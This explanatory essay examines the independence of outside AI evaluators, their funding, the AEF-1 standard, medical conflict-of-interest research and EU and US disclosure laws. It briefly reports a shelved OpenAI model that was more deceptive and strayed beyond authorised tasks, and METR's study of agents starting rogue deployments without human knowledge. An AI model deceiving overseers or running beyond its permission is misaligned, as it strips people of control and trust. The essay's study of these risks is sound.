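Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the access fell short of the pledge, but that the four groups were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

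### Dismissals and a shelved model at OpenAI

Employees who help outside evaluators need to know what they can safely say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

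The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still break a confidentiality rule while doing so. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, the dismissals could lead other employees who aren't sure which messages broke the rule to tell evaluators less.

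OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, announced about five weeks later, address this problem but also give the company more control. According to NPR, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can use a set process to get company statements about things they have learned informally. Employees on the list know they are allowed to talk, but an employee with a complaint about the company may be reluctant to ask to be added.

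OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model is evidence on the other side. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

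Shelving a finished model is expensive, especially when competitors are releasing theirs. OpenAI's decision to do so shows that its own tests can produce an unwelcome result and that managers will sometimes act on it. The decision is stronger evidence than a published warning about AI in general, since a delayed launch has little advertising value. The cost was limited because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode reveals little about how OpenAI treats researchers who take their concerns outside the company.

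### Who pays the evaluators

The three evaluators whose funding policies are described below all depend on the AI industry to some degree, but in different ways. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%. The employees gave from their personal holdings and attached no conditions. Transluce took no revenue from the companies themselves and has not carried out any paid evaluations.

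Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, got more than five times as much money from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, so a harsh report on OpenAI could in principle benefit some of Transluce's donors at Anthropic. A harsh report on Anthropic could cost those donors money, and might cost Transluce nearly a third of its income. There is no evidence that either possibility has affected its work. Outsiders can consider these possibilities only because Transluce publishes the percentages, which many research groups would not do.

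Transluce's conflict rules are fairly strict. It owns no shares in AI developers. Anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in one, including through a spouse or dependant, may not evaluate that developer's systems. When Transluce publishes findings on a system, it discloses money from the system's developer, that developer's immediate competitors and their employees. One gap is that the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so someone who left Anthropic in June with valuable shares and donated in July would not appear in the 32%.

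METR refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds, the UK government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money soon.

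METR still competes for staff with the companies it assesses. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on an effective altruism forum that it needs people who understand the latest safety research, and that they might otherwise work for AI developers. This competition helps explain why METR needs so much money. It also means that evaluators may go on to work for the companies they assess.

METR's donors have interests too. METR says that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and many of its donors presumably share that worry. If they favoured researchers whose methods tend to find danger, this could produce industrial selection in the opposite direction from the drug companies'. METR's record only partly fits that pattern. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and its best-known coding trial found that AI slowed programmers down. But it has also repeatedly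 said that developers' evidence of safety was inadequate, a conclusion that supports the case for more evaluation and therefore more funding. Readers should judge that conclusion on METR's reasons, as they would a company's.

Apollo Research generally asks a fair market price for its work because it wants evaluation to develop into a normal industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it does not take other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

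These rules prevent the crudest form of influence, paying more for a favorable report. But a paid evaluator still has reason to want repeat business, and a developer can hire someone else next time. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would address this by having the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Evaluators would then have no single company as their customer, but the industry would still be paying them.

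### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it and disclose potential conflicts. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. Transluce has promised to use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

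Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote the study of industry ties in social media research, thinks such rules make evaluators look more independent than they are. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities and the forum's members. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether readers would trust evaluators of oil companies if people with stakes in BP and Shell had funded those evaluators through a charity.

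He expected evaluators to reply that some donors had moved their shares into charitable funds, or that former employees had sold theirs. He argued that such replies miss the point, because the public has to be able to trust the structure as a whole. He cited METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment.

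The links he describes are a good reason for disclosure, but his map cannot show that they have changed any findings. Nobody has compared evaluators with and without these ties, as Oostrom did for drug trials. It is also unclear which result a donor with AI shares would prefer, because such a donor, like a developer, has mixed interests. The links also vary widely in strength. A direct donation from an Anthropic employee is a closer tie than a grant from a charity whose founder once invested in the company.

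Some people involved with the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. After reading it, he published a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He argues that the standard ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest and omits checks that are routine at medical and scientific journals.

Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection concerns timing. The checklist question covers only current jobs, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer "no". Disclosure rules at the journal *PNAS*, by contrast, cover the previous four years. Bak-Coleman found in METR's own disclosure that one evaluator on its November assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job there. The checklist question did not require the evaluators to disclose this, and a standard should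 not depend on them volunteering it.

He also names Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in 2025 and joined METR. Cunningham worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his recent job at OpenAI. A former employee may be too kind to old colleagues or hold a grudge against them. Cunningham had reportedly complained about OpenAI's research, so his conflict could have biased him against the company, but readers needed to know about the job in either case.

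AEF-1 also allows a competitor to have a financial interest in the evaluator if the evaluator discloses any shares the competitor holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Some medical bodies treat ties to a competitor much like ties to the company itself. Two US heart associations let a panel member with such a tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

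Family ties are another weak point. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then assesses the company, and says that no specific question in the checklist would catch this. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts might cover the case, but the evaluator would have to recognise the problem himself. More precise questions could close both this gap and the one over recent jobs.

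### Dependence on future access

Disclosure rules do much less to address an evaluator's need to be invited back. Bak-Coleman lists this among the problems that AEF-1 cannot solve, and METR has described how this need affects its work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to other private information. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such a deployment hard to stop.

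The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements. But they could redact their own information, and until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without METR telling the public. This could make publication selective. If six companies joined an assessment and the two with the worst safeguards dropped out after seeing their private results, readers would get an accurate report on the other four and would think the industry safer than it is.

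METR wrote that it designed the process this way partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it challenged relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but a customer or regulator would need a comparison to tell which company is the most careless, and that company would most want to avoid one. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises lets readers take them into account.

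Even a well-funded evaluator depends on the developer, because only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Until audit laws take effect, the developer can also choose its testers, and if it dislikes one evaluator's work it can invite another. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, a few weeks before the company announced METR's employee-like access.

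## Rules meant to protect research from its sponsors

Medicine and environmental science have dealt with powerful sponsors for much longer than AI research has. Both fields have rules to limit sponsors' influence, and researchers have tested whether some of those rules work. AI research has borrowed a few of these rules, usually in a weaker form.

### Registering trials in advance

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared the results of 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements from before and after pre-registration became standard. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a government agency, funded all of them. Trials of this size are nearly always published, so selective publication could not explain much of the increase in null results.

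| Published | Registered before publication | Trials | Benefit | No clear effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | None | 30 | 17 (57%) | 12 | 1 |
| 2000 or later | All | 25 | 2 (8%) | 22 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, close to the earlier 57%.

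Registration may not explain the drop in favourable results, because other things also changed around 2000. No earlier trial registered in advance and every later one did, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of the date. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became directly involved in running nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, and companies gave money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more common. But they say their study cannot show that registration caused the drop. Turner's finding that journals exaggerated newer antidepressants less than older ones is also consistent with an effect of registration, but has the same weakness.

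Registration prevents researchers from switching outcomes after seeing the data. Compulsory registration also exposes selective publication, because outsiders can list the registered trials that were never published. It does not stop a company from registering a trial that compares its product with a weak competitor.

Journals that publish technology research typically do not require registration, even for experiments on users' health, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Some AI companies register voluntarily, as Anthropic did for its skills trial, but researchers do not always follow voluntary plans closely. One of the 2020 election papers written with Meta disclosed about three dozen departures from its registered plan. Disclosing them was good practice, but someone could have decided on each departure after seeing results.

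A stricter version is the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish whatever the researchers find. This should prevent selective publication, unless a company that holds the data runs the analysis privately first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also warn that strict registration rules can penalise independent researchers, who often have to reanalyse old data because platforms won't give them new data.

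### Whether readers use disclosures

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, and it depends on readers discounting a conflicted study by roughly the right amount. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes an experiment from the same year in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 doctors to judge abstracts about three made-up drugs, randomly varying each trial's quality and funding. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them.

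The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that the doctors applied this discount even to large, well-designed trials. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. But some discount is reasonable even for an excellent trial, because readers cannot see any other trials the company ran but did not publish.

Other experiments found no such discount. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that abstracts with a funding disclosure scored 4.64 for credibility and those without one scored 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. The results may differ because the doctors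 in Kesselheim's experiment knew it was about funding disclosures, and may have given the answers they thought a careful doctor should give.

The most realistic test, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), used real manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The journal sent each paper's conflict declarations to some of its reviewers but not others, so that scores for the same paper could be compared. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Among papers with declared conflicts, reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.85 from those who did not. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so seeing a declaration probably lowered scores very little, if at all.

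Reviewers said conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them, but they may have had no way to do so. A reviewer who reads that an author consulted for a drug company does not learn from this whether to reduce the reported benefit by 5% or by half.

### Whether disclosure changes the adviser

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice more biased, for two reasons. Advisers may feel they have given fair warning and owe their listeners less, or they may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

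Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested this with a guessing game:

1. An adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 409 were filled. A partner saw only nine of the dots.
2. The partner earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high, and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.
3. Chance decided whether the partner would learn how the adviser was paid.

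Advisers recommended a number that was 29 too high on average without disclosure and 92 too high with it. With disclosure, their partners trusted them less but still did worse, guessing 100 too high instead of 14.

In a second experiment, advisers could choose between the conflicted payment scheme and one that rewarded accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted scheme. When they knew their partners would find out, only 33% did. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 too high instead of 62, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

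These were short games with strangers, so the effect sizes probably do not carry over to published research. The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts is more useful. A professor who would be embarrassed to declare a consulting fee from an AI company can refuse it, but an economist employed by OpenAI has a conflict whenever he studies ChatGPT, so a disclosure rule cannot prompt him to avoid it.

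Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where people expect advisers to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments favourable to disclosure mostly involve deliberate lies. Some of these experiments also reveal the lie to listeners or punish the adviser automatically. Cain and Banker argue that most doctors with conflicts of interest sincerely believe their own advice. The same is probably true of most researchers at AI companies, so they would have no lie to be embarrassed about.

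### Disclosure rules in journals and at AI conferences

Medical journals largely follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* covers jobs, consulting, shares, patents and paid testimony, and notes that rivalries and intellectual beliefs can also create conflicts. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, also asks authors to describe any steps they took to limit a conflict's influence. Knowing that an outside statistician ran the analysis, for example, is more useful to a reader than a list of payments.

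AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, whose rules are newer:

| Venue | What authors must declare | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Funding and financial ties from the previous 36 months, including donated computing | Readers of the final paper |
| ICML | Conflicts that could reasonably seem to influence the paper | Senior organisers during review, then readers of a brief statement |
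| ACL, as of February 2025 | No mandatory statement | Nobody |

NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* applies only after a paper is accepted. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* is unusually specific in naming industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. ICML withholds this information from reviewers, who are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, although the organisers may share limited details. Judging by the emergency medicine trial, reviewers might not have used the information anyway. Bosten and Kleinberg identified the gap at ACL, the main association for research on language technology, and proposed a simple checkbox.

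None of these rules covers a company's blog post or a report on its own website, where developers publish much of their research on benefits and risks. Where rules do exist, researchers don't always follow them. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies* identified 116 authors of bowel disease research who had received relevant payments, of whom 89 disclosed all of them, 12 disclosed some and 15 disclosed none. US law makes such omissions easier to catch by requiring drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors in a public database. AI companies have no similar duty to report their payments to academics.

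Disclosure can discourage avoidable ties and, with a complete record, help outsiders detect industrial selection. It leaves selective publication and design choice untouched.

### Separating the money from the choice of projects

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, whose interests often conflict, each provide about half of its core budget. A committee of scientists, rather than the funders, selects and oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews the finished work. The institute publishes the results alongside the review committee's commentary, regardless of which funder they favor.

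Its best-known project was a check on two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A 1995 study used American Cancer Society records on about 550,000 adults and found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied on both when it tightened its limits in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

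Harvard and the American Cancer Society gave the data to the institute instead, and it chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the records and reran the analysis with many alternative methods. In 2000 it reported differences of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the originals, so research that carmakers had helped pay for supported limits on pollution from their products. The team also found complications, including a weaker link among better-educated people and a link between deaths and another pollutant, sulphur dioxide.

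The institute has also published corrections that favoured industry. In 2002 researchers on another of its projects found that their software's default settings had exaggerated the short-term effect of particles. The institute published their revised analysis, which lowered the estimated rise in deaths for a given increase in pollution from 0.41% to 0.21%.

This arrangement blocks industrial selection and removes the sponsor's control over publication, but it does not give researchers access to data. The reanalysis was possible because Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to it, and a similar institute for AI could not make OpenAI hand over ChatGPT conversations. A fund supported only by AI companies would also lack a second funder with opposing interests, although independent committees could still choose the projects.

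### What a research contract should say

An academic who works with a company's data usually signs a contract first, and the terms can matter more than the size of the grant. The most important term is the right to publish, because without it the company can suppress a sound study. A reasonable clause gives the company a fixed period to check for private or confidential information, but no power to reject conclusions or extend the deadline. The researcher should also keep the right to publish if the company ends the project early. Otherwise the company could watch the results come in and then cancel the study, as US school districts allege Meta did with Project Mercury.

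A right to publish is worth much less if the company decides which data the researcher can see. In its January 2026 revision, ICMJE (2026) added a section saying that research agreements should expressly give authors access to the supporting data. When academics and company staff write a paper together, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis. In many of the highly cited trials that Siena and colleagues examined, only company analysts had worked on the data.

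Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a current project in which Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenagers who use its platforms. The arrangement guarantees publication, but the laboratories may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. They therefore cannot look for a pattern that Meta's internal research had found: material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

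Contracts should also let researchers check that the data are complete. In an earlier project, Social Science One, academics waited almost two years for Facebook data. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the data omitted nearly half of the users whose political leanings Facebook had identified. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate. For experiments on a live product, contracts should require the company to report any changes to it, since Meta's 63 emergency measures affected the 2020 election studies.

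Good contract clauses prevent selective publication and some design choices, but only in projects the company agrees to start. The company can still choose academics whose methods it likes. For example, OpenAI's own panel chooses which projects receive its grants for research on teenagers. The ICMJE's recommendations also apply only to medical journals, so they would cover a trial of a therapy chatbot published in one but not a conference paper on the same product.

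### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers get data without the company's consent. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Researchers can already collect public data from these services. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data:

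1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and promise to publish her results free of charge.
2. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.

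The Commission's detailed rules list the results of tests on new features as an example of what researchers may request. Such requests could reveal internal experiments that a company chose not to publish, if researchers know enough to ask for them.

Access to public data, the simpler part of the law, started badly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the process so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Internal data will be harder to obtain and check, because the company still extracts them, as Facebook did for Social Science One.

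Article 40 applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated it or it is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. But designating ChatGPT as a search engine would raise a dispute over whether Article 40 covers all conversations or only searches, which would leave out conversations such as a user telling ChatGPT about her loneliness.

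The law also lets researchers request internal data only to study "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public health. An economist who wanted to check a claim that a chatbot saves workers seven hours a week would probably not qualify. Article 40 therefore weakens companies' control over data and publication in research on harms, but leaves their control over the evidence on benefits largely intact.

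### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) summarise the main duties.

| Law | In effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections |
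| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework explains how a developer tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds one. Under SB 53, the developer writes the framework itself, including the thresholds that trigger action. It must follow the published framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also disclose to what extent it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying that it used none. It may redact trade secrets and security information if it describes the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

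Incident reports make it harder for a company to hide an accident, but they do not reveal a study that found a problem before any accident occurred. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A finding that a chatbot worsens some users' depression would fall well outside that definition, as would any research on jobs or productivity.

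SB 53's whistleblower rules protect certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. The rules do not list outside evaluators among the recipients of such reports, so they would not clearly protect an employee who raised the concern with an evaluator such as METR.

Illinois's audit requirement is the strongest of these duties because a developer cannot decline it. Its value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor and what the auditor can examine. If an auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework would pass easily. Standards such as AEF-1 could help define what makes an auditor independent, once they cover auditors' recent jobs and family ties.

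The penalties in New York's law are modest for the companies it covers. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue. A developer might care more about the embarrassment of a public violation than about the fine.
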